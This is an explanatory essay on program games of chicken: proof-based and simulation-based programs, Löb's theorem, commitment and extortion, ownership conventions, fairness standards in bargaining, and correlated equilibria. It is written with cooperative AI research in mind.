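The entries for the two constant programs follow from their definitions. The copy-only program goes straight against everything except its copy. A responder can verify this by reading the program's text, so the responder swerves. The fair program can prove that Always Swerve swerves, so it swerves too. It can't prove that Always Straight or the copy-only program swerves, because neither does against it, so it goes straight and crashes into both.

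Two identical responders cannot prove what the other will do. They do the same thing, so if each proved that the other goes straight, both would swerve and the proof would be wrong. If each proved that the other swerves, both would go straight, and that proof would be wrong too. Both therefore play their default action.

A responder also plays its default move against the fair program, because it can't prove which move the fair program will make. If it proved that the fair program swerves, it would go straight. But the fair program swerves only after proving that the responder swerves, so one of the two proofs would have a false conclusion. To prove that the fair program goes straight, the responder would have to prove that no proof of its own swerving exists. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so proving that something has no proof amounts to proving that the system is consistent.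 Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The fair program finds no proof either, so it goes straight. If it found a proof that the responder swerves, the responder could use that proof to show that the fair program swerves, and would then go straight. A responder that swerves by default therefore yields to the fair program, and one that goes straight by default crashes into it.

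### What the table implies for a designer

Always Straight, the copy-only program and the fair program never yield, so their rows contain no −1. But each crashes against Always Straight, as any program that never yields must.

Two fair programs form a program equilibrium. An opponent that goes straight against the fair program crashes, and one that swerves gets 0 if the fair program can prove this and −1 if it can't, so no designer can get more than 0 against it. Two copy-only programs are also in equilibrium, but it is as brittle as in the prisoner's dilemma. The designer of a fair program doesn't need to know the other fair program's text, or even the language it is written in.

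If responders swerve by default, the fair program also does at least as well as Always Straight against every program in the table except Always Swerve. It wins against these responders and doesn't crash into other fair programs. If responders go straight by default, the fair program crashes into them, whereas Always Straight makes them yield.

Barasz and colleagues considered it a flaw that the fair program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Their improved version, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. In chicken, PrudentBot would swerve only if it could prove that the opponent swerves for it and goes straight against Always Straight. It would therefore win against Always Swerve but still swerve for fair programs and copies of itself.

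They also showed that no program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. For example, a program that swerves only for programs that yield to Always Straight would punish exactly the programs that refuse to yield.

### Why two fair programs swerve for each other

The remaining entry in the table is the most surprising. Each fair program searches for a proof that the other will swerve, and neither makes the first move. Yet in the equivalent case for the prisoner's dilemma, both programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in that case, about 95% predicted that the programs would find no proof and defect.

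The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove the statement "if S has a proof in that system, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both fair programs swerve. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Each program can then find a proof that the other one swerves, so each swerves, and S is true.
2. This reasoning uses nothing except the definitions of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out too. It proves that if S has a proof, then S is true.
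3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
4. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both swerve.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let P be the sentence "if P has a proof, then both programs swerve". Suppose P has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that P has one. Combining this with P, it can prove that both programs swerve, and by step 1 they then do. So if P has a proof, both programs swerve. This is what P states, so the argument is a proof of P, and therefore both programs swerve.

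The same argument doesn't show that both go straight, because a fair program goes straight only when it fails to find a proof. Critch and colleagues studied a program with the opposite rule, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect, even though it looks more trusting than the fair program. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem they do. In chicken, two such programs would crash. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to adopt the fair rule instead.

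The fair program wins against this trusting one. Critch and colleagues left this match-up as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system with an argument from symmetry. Swapping the two actions throughout one program turns it into the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. Since the fair program never swerves for an opponent that goes straight, it must go straight while the trusting program swerves.

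A rule meant to keep a program from being taken advantage of can make it aggressive. One example is a program that goes straight if it can prove that swerving would make the other side go straight. In logic, "if I swerve, the other goes straight" is true whenever the program doesn't swerve. A proof that the program goes straight is therefore enough to establish the condition, which makes going straight self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues had stated that the prisoner's dilemma version cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program once its limit on proof length is high enough. The chicken version would behave the same way as Always Straight.

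Löb's theorem also settles some contests between responders, and the order in which each program searches for proofs can decide who yields. Suppose Alice's responder first looks for a proof that Bob's swerves, and then for a proof that it goes straight, while Bob's searches in the opposite order. A proof that Alice's program goes straight and Bob's swerves would make both programs do exactly that. The statement is self-fulfilling, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and Alice wins. The opposite statement isn't self-fulfilling in this way, because Alice's program would act on a proof that Bob's goes straight only if its first search had failed, and the system can't prove that one of its own searches fails.

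### When proof searches have limits

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This version implies that two fair programs with different limits still cooperate, as long as both limits are high enough.

If one program's limit on proof length is too low, it finds no proof and goes straight. The other program can't prove that the first will swerve, so it also goes straight and they crash. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few to write a proof even about a program that always does the same thing, while a billion are certainly enough. So a fair program with a ten-character limit behaves in practice like Always Straight. It wins against Always Swerve, where a more thorough fair program would only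 tie, but it crashes into every other fair program.

Unequal limits also change what happens when a responder meets the fair program. If one program can search much further than its opponent, it can check every proof the opponent could find, and so prove what the opponent will do. The table gives the responder's payoff first and the fair program's second.

| Responder's default | Responder searches much further | Fair program searches much further |
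|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Go straight | −1, 1 | −10, −10 |

If the responder searches much further than the fair program, it works out what the fair program will do and makes the best reply. The fair program swerves only if it finds a proof that the responder swerves. No such proof can be true, because the responder would go straight if the fair program swerved. So the fair program goes straight and the responder swerves, whatever the responder's default is.

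If the fair program searches much further, the responder finds no proof of what the fair program will do, because acting on such a proof would change the fair program's action and make the proof false. The responder therefore plays its default action, and the fair program proves this and plays the same action. With a responder that swerves by default, whichever program searches further gets the worse of its two possible payoffs. The responder gets −1 instead of 0, and the fair program gets 0 instead of 1. This is a smaller-scale version of the paradox of omniscience. A responder that goes straight by default, however, gains by searching further because it avoids a crash.

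When the limits are similar, each program would have to prove that a search about as long as its own fails. Duclaux and colleagues explain why such a proof can be too long to find. A program could be written to swerve if it finds a proof that it will go straight, and to go straight otherwise. It can't find such a proof, because finding one would make it swerve, so its search fails and it goes straight. A short enough proof of that failure would also prove that the program goes straight, so the search would have found it. The failure can always be proved by checking every possible proof up to the limit, but the resulting proof can be far longer than the limit.

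Nobody knows in general how much longer it has to be. Duclaux and colleagues connect their undecided cases to an open question about how briefly a system can prove that it contains no short contradiction. They assume by convention that no such proof fits within the limit, then repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption. Under the first assumption, a responder with a limit similar to the fair program's behaves as it does when neither has a limit, so its default action decides whether it yields or crashes.

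The formalisation is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines. For twelve programs, it settles 69 of the 78 possible match-ups, and the other nine depend on the open question. It also includes a version of PrudentBot with a limited proof search. Two copies of this version defect against each other under the formalisation's convention and cooperate under the opposite assumption. If they defect in the prisoner's dilemma, they lose the gains from cooperation. In chicken they would crash, so PrudentBot's extra check, which lets it beat Always Swerve, could make it crash into its own copy.

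### Programs that simulate each other

A program can predict its opponent by running it instead of proving what it will do. Such proofs are hard to produce about a large neural network. A simulator that always makes the best reply yields to an opponent committed to going straight, but one that copies the opponent's move goes straight too.

Two programs that always simulate each other would never finish. Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that sometimes acts without simulating its opponent. In chicken, it might swerve immediately 1% of the time and otherwise run the other program on its own text and copy the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one swerves immediately, after about 99 simulations on average. Each program above it in the chain copies this, so both swerve. Against Always Straight, the program goes straight 99% of the time, for an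 average payoff of −9.91.

This isn't quite an equilibrium in chicken. If both programs nearly always swerve, an opponent gains 1 whenever it goes straight and loses 1 whenever the copying program does. Exact copying would cancel the gain, but the program copies only 99% of the time. An opponent that goes straight once in 2,000 games comes out ahead, though only by about 0.0000025 per game. Cooper and colleagues found a more serious form of this problem in three-player games, where they proved that simulation-based programs without shared random numbers can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

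With shared random numbers, the improved programs can reach every pair of payoffs above the minimax. They act as if the two sides were playing many rounds. Each program uses the shared numbers to decide which round it is in, simulates all the earlier rounds, and chooses its action based on the whole history. It also treats any use of private random numbers as a breach. Suppose both sides swerve until one goes straight, after which the other always goes straight. A designer whose program breaks this pattern gains 1 in that round and then gets at most −1 in every later round. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, 99 more rounds follow on average, so the expected loss far exceeds the gain. In this example, the threat works as long as the chance of stopping is below one-half.

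This depends on the simulated program not knowing that it is in a simulation. Otherwise it could swerve in the simulation and go straight in the real game. In Cooper and colleagues' design, a program can't tell whether any later rounds exist, so it can't tell whether another program is simulating it. The programs must also store the results of earlier simulations, because otherwise the number of simulations grows so fast that the expected running time is infinite.

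The simulation-based programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, so unlike the copy-only program, they don't depend on the opponent's exact text. But in chicken, they still have to crash into Always Straight most of the time to punish it fully.

### Yielding only to an unconditional opponent

A program can compromise by insisting on its best outcome against most opponents but making an exception for those that can't back down. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how this can fail. In its example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each assistant names one of three time slots, and the people meet only if the slots match.

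| What the assistants name | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both name slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They name different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Alice expects Bob to submit a program that names slot 2, his favourite, unless her program is exactly "always slot 1", in which case it names slot 1. This program is sensible for Bob because it gets him 3 from anyone willing to accept slot 2 and still gets him a meeting with someone who won't move. But it gives Alice a reason to submit "always slot 1", since that is the only way to get her favourite slot. If Bob expects the same kind of program from her, he submits "always slot 2". The two programs then name different slots, and both sides get nothing.

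Alice doesn't need much confidence to make this mistake. Always naming slot 2 guarantees her 1. Always naming slot 1 gets her 3 if Bob has submitted the program with the exception and 0 if he has submitted "always slot 2", so committing to slot 1 is better if she thinks the exception is more than one-third likely. In chicken, the probability must be above 9/11, because a failed commitment leaves her 9 worse off than yielding, rather than 1 worse off.

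DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each program is the best one given what its designer believes, even if the beliefs are wrong. A folk theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that designers correctly anticipate each other's programs. The paper proposes a renegotiation program, which lets two programs that would otherwise clash agree on a better outcome.

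An exception that depends on exact text is also easy to trigger or miss by accident. If Bob's program in chicken yields only to the exact text of Always Straight, it would crash into a copy of Always Straight with a harmless comment added. One program in the Lean formalisation makes the same kind of exception without comparing text, by simulating how its opponent would treat an unconditional defector and then doing the opposite of what the opponent would do. In chicken, it would win against any program that yields to Always Straight and yield to any that doesn't. Two copies of it would crash, because each would find that the other yields to Always Straight and would therefore go straight.

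### The price of refusing to yield

A program that refuses to yield deters only opponents that read it and prefer yielding to a crash. Some opponents go straight anyway, perhaps because they submitted Always Straight before they could read Bob's program, cannot read it, or prefer a crash to yielding. These undeterrable opponents make up a share *u* of the opponents that Bob's program meets.

If Bob submits a responder, every opponent that knows this goes straight, and he gets −1 each time. Suppose he submits a fair program instead, and the opponents he can deter provably swerve. He gets 0 against them and −10 against the rest, for an average of −10*u*, where *u* is the share of opponents he can't deter. Refusing to yield is therefore better only if *u* is below 10%. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing face, the limit is 0.1%.

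This assumes that every opponent would take advantage of a responder. If some would swerve for either program, Bob gets 0 from them both ways, and only the other opponents affect the comparison. He saves 1 with each opponent he deters and loses 9 more than he would by yielding with each one he can't, so to come out ahead he needs to deter more than nine opponents for every one he can't.

Bob can lose less against an undeterrable opponent by going straight only some of the time. If his program goes straight against a committed opponent with probability *s*, the opponent expects 1 − 11*s*, which is 0 when *s* is 1/11, or about 9%. Mutual swerving also gives the opponent 0, so it no longer gains by committing. Against an undeterrable opponent, Bob expects −1 − 9*s*, which is about −1.82 at that probability.

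| Chance that Bob goes straight against a committed opponent | Opponent's payoff from committing | Bob's payoff against an undeterrable opponent | Better than always yielding if *u* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | — |
| 1/11 | 0 | −1.82 | 55% |
| 1/2 | −4.5 | −5.5 | 18% |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | 10% |

If Bob goes straight with probability exactly 1/11, the opponent is indifferent between committing and not committing, so Bob should choose a slightly higher probability. At 10%, committing lowers the opponent's expected payoff by 0.1, and refusing is better for Bob than yielding as long as *u* is below about 53%.

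Partial refusal looks even better when crashes are severe. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing face, a one-in-1,001 chance of going straight removes the opponent's gain. Bob's expected payoff against an undeterrable opponent is then about −2, so refusing this rarely is better than always yielding if fewer than about half the opponents he meets are undeterrable. Refusing every time would be better than always yielding only if fewer than one in a thousand were.

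But the opponent has to estimate a small probability correctly. If Bob's program goes straight one time in eleven and the opponent thinks it does so 5% of the time, the opponent expects to gain 0.45 by committing. In a program game, the opponent can read the exact probability. In other settings, Bob could leave a margin for error by going straight more often, but each extra percentage point lowers his payoff by 0.09 against an opponent that can't be deterred.

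Even when refusing to yield deters Always Straight, programs that don't refuse benefit too. In a population of fair programs with a small share *d* of Always Straight, a fair program averages −10*d*. Always Swerve averages only −*d*, because it loses less against Always Straight and the fair programs swerve against it too. Designers therefore have a reason to switch to Always Swerve and leave the deterring to others. If Always Swerve becomes more than half of the population and Always Straight is rare, responders that swerve by default do better than both Always Swerve and the fair program. If Always Swerve exceeds 10/11 of the population, Always Straight also does better than both.

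## Why "never give in to extortion" is unclear in symmetric chicken

A program that yields to some opponents and refuses others needs a rule for telling them apart. A popular rule is never to give in to extortion, because nobody gains by threatening an agent who always refuses. This works well against a blackmailer, but it is much harder to apply in chicken, where both drivers have the same options and payoffs and either can call the other the extorter.

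### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer who has information that would cost him and his victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. He can start a program that will publish it unless she sends him $1,000, and neither of them can stop the program any other way. He predicts her behaviour perfectly and starts the program only if he expects her to pay.

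Suppose she learns that the program is running. Paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000, so a victim who considers only the consequences of her choice now will pay. The blackmailer started the program because he foresaw this. He doesn't blackmail victims who would refuse, so they lose nothing.

Under *functional decision theory*, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, including results that come about because someone predicted that output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later set out the theory in a philosophy journal. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed on an internet forum in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in. Both theories recommend refusing the blackmailer.

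Refusing to pay can be worse than paying when threateners predict badly. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's $10,000 and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she is sure he won't pay, she has no reason to threaten him. But if someone threatens him anyway and carries it out, he loses $10,000. Refusing is therefore better than paying only if fewer than one in ten of the people who would threaten a payer would also carry out the threat against a refuser.

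In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the 2017 paper, which he had reviewed for a journal. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never face a similar threat again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, because by then it is too late to avoid the blackmail. He accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

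Schwarz also accepts that agents that refuse to pay may receive fewer threats, and that an engineer designing an agent for its whole lifetime should take this into account. But the engineer could get the same protection by building an agent with ordinary reasoning and enough pride to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying. This is the same idea as giving drivers a preference for going straight. The designer of a program for chicken is in the engineer's position, so the argument about what to do once a threat has arrived matters less, but the designer still has to decide what counts as a threat.

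### When both drivers refuse

Suppose Alice applies the rule to chicken. She reasons that if Bob goes straight, he is trying to extort the road from her, so she should go straight too, and that he won't try if he expects this. Bob can reason the same way about Alice. If each expects the other to go straight, both refuse to give in and both get −10.

In blackmail, only the victim can claim to be refusing extortion. She has nothing to refuse until the blackmailer threatens her, and if he leaves her alone, her policy of refusing does him no harm. In chicken, going straight is both the refusal and the threat, so an observer who sees Alice do it can't tell whether she is resisting Bob or trying to make him yield.

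Being able to read the opponent's program helps a little, because it shows what the opponent would do against other players. Always Straight goes straight even against Always Swerve, so it can't be merely resisting extortion. Alice could use this as a test by writing a program that goes straight against any opponent that goes straight against Always Swerve, and swerves against everyone else. Two copies of this program would swerve against each other, and so would this program and the fair program.

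But PrudentBot, which swerves only for opponents that both swerve for it and go straight against Always Straight, wins against Always Swerve. Alice's program therefore treats it as an extorter and goes straight. PrudentBot finds no proof that her program will swerve, so it goes straight too, and they crash. PrudentBot's designer might reasonably say that going straight against a program that swerves for everyone isn't extortion.

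### Looking for a baseline

People usually distinguish extortion from trade by comparing a proposal with the *default*, which is what would have happened without it. A customer who refuses to pay a baker for bread is no worse off than if the baker had offered nothing, but a shopkeeper who refuses to pay someone for not breaking a window may end up with a broken one.

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives formal conditions. The extorter either leaves the default in place or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter decides whether to carry out the threat. It is extortion if all of the following hold:

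- The extorter's best outcome is for the victim to surrender.
- The victim prefers the default to surrendering.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than dropping it, and also worse than the default.
- The victim prefers the default to having the threat carried out.

The last condition distinguishes extortion from an ordinary threat to walk away from a deal. In the button example, Alice's threat meets every condition if the default is that both people keep their money.

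In chicken, suppose the default is that both drivers swerve, and Bob threatens to go straight. If Alice swerves, he gets 1, his best outcome, and she gets −1 instead of the default 0. If she goes straight and he carries out the threat, both get −10. He would do better to swerve and get −1, so his threat is extortion. Other defaults give different results.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Is it extortion if Alice threatens to go straight? | Is it extortion if Bob threatens to go straight? |
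|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Alice goes straight, Bob swerves | 1, −1 | No | Yes |
| Alice swerves, Bob goes straight | −1, 1 | Yes | No |
| Both go straight | −10, −10 | No | No |

So the payoffs alone allow every possible answer, and everything depends on which default the drivers accept.

Real disputes can also depend on what counts as the default. Armstrong notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, Americans took it for granted that there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union took it for granted that a country could put missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were heading for the blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war. With that default, as in the last row of the table, almost nothing would count as extortion. In a dispute over a pay cut, the union may say the default is the company's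 long-standing policy of decent pay, while managers say the default is a profitable company.

Armstrong thinks that choosing some default matters more than choosing the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it. His later post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* distinguishes threatening to hurt someone from threatening to ruin a shared deal. This distinction also depends on the default. A driver who demands the whole road is an extorter if the two drivers would normally pass each other safely, but is just bargaining hard if they can't pass without agreeing on who gives way.

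### Other tests for extortion

One reply to Armstrong suggested defining the default as what the other side would do if it thought extortion and trade were impossible. This works for the button, because Alice wouldn't spend $500 to destroy Bob's money if she knew she could get nothing for it. In chicken, Bob's default depends on how Alice behaves when threats can't influence her. If she always goes straight, he would swerve, so by this test his going straight is attempted extortion. If she always swerves, he would go straight anyway, so doing so isn't extortion.

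A simpler suggestion is that extortion leaves the victim worse off than if the other person had never come along. People who buy insurance are glad that the insurer exists, but the victims of a protection racket would prefer a world without the gang. Suppose a driver in chicken gets 0 for meeting nobody and −1 for yielding. Whoever yields would then be better off alone, so the driver who wins always counts as the extorter, even if they won by standing up to a bully.

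If we instead ask what each driver would do alone, neither is an extorter. Each would go straight on an empty road, so neither goes out of their way to hurt the other by going straight when they meet.

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal or morally expected course of events. His hardest cases were those in which the two differ. For example, an owner who beats a slave every day might propose to skip a beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested using whichever course of events the person receiving the proposal prefers.

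In chicken, the payoffs don't show that either driver owes the other the road. If custom is unclear as well, each driver can point to a preferred course of events in which the other swerves. Both then count as threateners under Nozick's suggestion. His approach becomes useful once there is a rule of the road, because the driver with the right of way isn't threatening anyone by using it.

### What ownership adds

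Maynard Smith described a strategy called *bourgeois*, in which an animal escalates when defending its own territory and gives way when intruding on another's. Suppose two drivers follow it, and each is the owner half the time. They never crash, and each averages 0. A driver who always goes straight against this strategy gets 1 as owner and −10 as intruder, for an average of −4.5. A driver who always swerves averages −0.5. Both do worse than a driver who follows the convention, so it is stable.

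The opposite convention, in which the intruder wins and the owner gives way, is just as stable, because nothing in the payoffs favours owners. To coordinate, the drivers need only a visible difference between them and a shared rule for which of them swerves. If two drivers follow opposite conventions, they crash when the one who follows the owner-wins convention is the owner, and both swerve otherwise, so each averages −5.

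They must also agree about who owns what. If each driver independently mistakes their role with probability *e*, they crash when the intruder thinks they are the owner and the owner makes no mistake, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*). At an error rate of 1%, they crash almost 1% of the time and average about −0.1, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. The convention is therefore useful only if the error rate is below about 1%.

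Myerson uses the game of claiming an asset to explain how ideas of justice can influence selfish people. Someone who expects the other person to claim the asset does better to defer, even if she doesn't care about justice. Similarly, a handshake can transfer property without moving anything because it changes what both people expect, and so how they have reason to act.

When both drivers share an idea of ownership, "never give in to extortion" becomes clear advice. The owner should refuse to yield, and the other driver can swerve without giving in to extortion. The advice works much worse between groups with different conventions. Myerson observes that societies coordinate better when people believe their principles of justice are universal, but that this belief makes it harder to recognise other societies' rules. He adds that in international conflicts, each side has regularly failed to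 understand what the other considers just.

A convention can also encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. If the road belongs to whoever commits first, for example, both drivers have a reason to enter a commitment race.

### Two ideas of a fair outcome

Drivers who have no convention might still agree on what is fair, and call any demand for more than that extortion. Fairness is easiest to settle in symmetric chicken. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out that every impartial standard of fairness recommends equal expected payoffs in a symmetric game, provided the players can use a shared random signal. In chicken that payoff is 0. When the players' positions differ, reasonable standards can recommend different payoffs.

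*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions rest on different principles. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains and assumes that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and instead requires that a player shouldn't lose when the possibilities improve in their favour.

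Suppose winning is worth 3 to Alice instead of 1, and the other payoffs stay the same. The drivers can use a shared random number to decide who gets the road. If Alice gets it 40% of the time, she averages 0.6 and Bob averages 0.2, so both do better than if both always swerved. How often she should get it depends on the standard of fairness and on the baseline from which the drivers measure their gains.

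| Baseline | Alice's share of wins under Nash | Alice's share of wins under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Crash: −10 each | 100% | 63% |
| Minimax payoff: −1 each | 50% | 50% |
| Both swerve: 0 each | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Compared with a crash, Alice gains 13 by winning and 9 by yielding, while Bob gains 11 by winning and 9 by yielding. The product of their gains is 117 if Alice always wins and 99 if Bob always wins, and no mix of the two outcomes gives more than 117. The Nash solution therefore has Alice win every time. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has her win 63% of the time, which gives each driver about 89% of their largest possible gain.

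Suppose Alice's program accepts only the Nash solution and Bob's accepts only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with a crash as the baseline for both. Whenever the random number lets Bob go straight under his standard, Alice's program goes straight too, so they crash 37% of the time. Alice averages about −1.8 and Bob about −4.3, so both do worse than if they had yielded every time. Each program rejected a demand its designer considered unfair.

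The two solutions agree in the other rows of the table, but Alice's share still changes with the baseline. If one driver uses the minimax payoff as the baseline and the other uses mutual swerving, they can crash even when they use the same solution.

A standard that everyone accepted would help. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that the Nash solution may be a good *Schelling point*, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. But *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) notes that researchers widely accept that no single approach to bargaining is correct. The table shows only the two best-known solutions.

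Stastny and colleagues studied learning programs that judge the outcomes of the same game by different standards. In one game, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose one action, 2 and 2 if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. A player who wants the largest total prefers the first outcome, and a player who cares most about the worse-off person prefers the second. The Nash bargaining solution is to toss a shared coin to pick between these outcomes, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. They found that learning methods that usually produce cooperation failed when the players had different standards.

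Cooperation increased significantly when the programs could switch between standards. But if a program readily accepts the other side's standard, the other side has a reason to insist on whichever standard favours it. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a basic trade-off between cooperating reliably and resisting exploitation.

### Yudkowsky and Soto on updatelessness

In a 2024 online essay, the researcher Martín Soto argued that being updateless is unlikely to be enough for very capable AI systems to avoid these problems, though some people expect it to be. An updateless agent can keep the other side's move from influencing its choice, but it then relies more heavily on its initial beliefs.

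Two drivers who follow the same theory can therefore crash. Suppose each starts out 95% confident that the other will swerve regardless of what they do themselves. Going straight then has an expected payoff of 0.45 and swerving has one of −0.05, so both go straight. Each chose the best policy given their initial beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong.

Yudkowsky replied that Soto was wrong to suggest that updateless agents are afraid of information. In his view, they can learn anything safely because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. The only exception would be if someone punished them specifically for learning something, and anyone who did so should end up worse off for it.

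He had made a related argument about commitment races, which he thought could happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. If someone demands $6 of a $10 prize that he thinks they should split equally, he accepts just rarely enough that they can expect no more than $5 on average. A program can use the same kind of probabilistic refusal in chicken. Committing earlier doesn't help the other side, because his response depends on the size of the demand, not its timing.

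Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn and can plan in advance to use what they learn. But they must also decide in advance how their actions should depend on what they learn, and no rule for this is best for every set of starting beliefs. Agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash, just as they may have different ideas of fairness. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent AI systems would agree closely enough to avoid these clashes.

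Soto argued that being clever may not be enough for such systems to solve the problem, because some tasks become harder as everyone becomes more capable. A stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* supports Soto on this point. If two updateless agents both refuse to let their choices depend on the other's demand, they are back in a simultaneous game of chicken. The essay also examines the advice to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. Following this advice prevents conflict if nearly everyone else follows it too, or if the other side chooses its policy as a best reply. But an agent following it doesn't choose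 its own policy as a best reply to the other side's, so it can't be sure that the other side will do so.

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to handle honest disagreements about fairness. Each side lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each outcome after that is worse for the side making the list and slightly worse for the other side. If the fair outcome gives each side 100, for example, the next might give 98 to the side making the list and 99 to the other. The two sides settle on an outcome where their lists meet, which is usually less than ideal but better than a fight. Neither side gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

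According to the essay, an aggressive agent might still decline to take part. If it expects the other side to back down without the procedure, it may fear that agreeing would make the other side bolder, since a clash would then do less damage. The other side could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the aggressive agent had declined, which is harder than proving what its program does now.

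Yudkowsky's rule is clearest in symmetric chicken, where both sides can agree that 0 each is fair. But like any refusal, it can't stop an opponent who has already committed. In the discussion of commitment races, Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have. Soto thought that agents with sensible starting beliefs might coordinate well enough for the problem to almost disappear in practice.

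## Deciding by lot or by turns who yields

In symmetric chicken neither driver has a better claim to the road, so they could toss a coin for it, or take turns if they expect to meet again. With the standard payoffs, both methods give each driver 0 on average, the same as mutual swerving. But mutual swerving is unstable, because a driver who expects the other to swerve can gain 1 by going straight. After a coin toss, the loser expects the winner to go straight, and would be 9 worse off going straight too than swerving.

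### A shared signal

A traffic light settles which driver yields. A driver with a green light expects the cross traffic to stop, so driving on is safe. A driver with a red light expects the cross traffic to keep moving, so stopping is best even if no police are watching. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called *correlated equilibrium*, in 1974. A shared random signal assigns each player an action, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys.

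Aumann's example is a chicken game with different payoffs from the standard ones.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers randomise independently, each swerves two-thirds of the time in the mixed equilibrium and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. If a referee instead picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability one-third, and tells each driver only their own move, each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

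Both drivers have reason to obey. If the referee tells Alice to go straight, she knows Bob has been told to swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. If the referee tells her to swerve, Bob is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so she expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from going straight.

This works only because each driver sees only their own instruction. If Alice knew that both instructions were to swerve, she would go straight and get 7. The referee can do slightly better by choosing the outcome where both swerve half the time and each lopsided outcome a quarter of the time. Each driver then averages 5.25, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both of them. An open coin toss between the two lopsided outcomes gives them only 4.5 each, less than they get by randomising independently.

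In the standard game, the two payoffs add up to 0 in every outcome without a crash, so any even-handed plan that avoids crashes gives each driver 0 on average. A referee can still make it rare for one driver to swerve while the other goes straight. The referee can tell both drivers to swerve as often as nine times in eleven, and tell each driver to swerve alone one time in eleven. A driver told to swerve then faces a 10% chance that the other is going straight, which is just high enough to make swerving no worse than going straight.

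Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that players reach a correlated equilibrium without a referee if they maximise their expected payoffs, treat each other's choices like any other uncertainty, share the same starting beliefs, and all know this about each other. In chicken, a driver goes straight only if the other is at least nine times as likely to swerve as to go straight. Each outcome in which only one driver swerves must therefore be at least nine times as likely as a crash, so such players crash at most one time in nineteen. Two drivers who always crash because each is 95% sure the other will swerve can't have started from the same beliefs.

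### Tossing a coin that neither side controls

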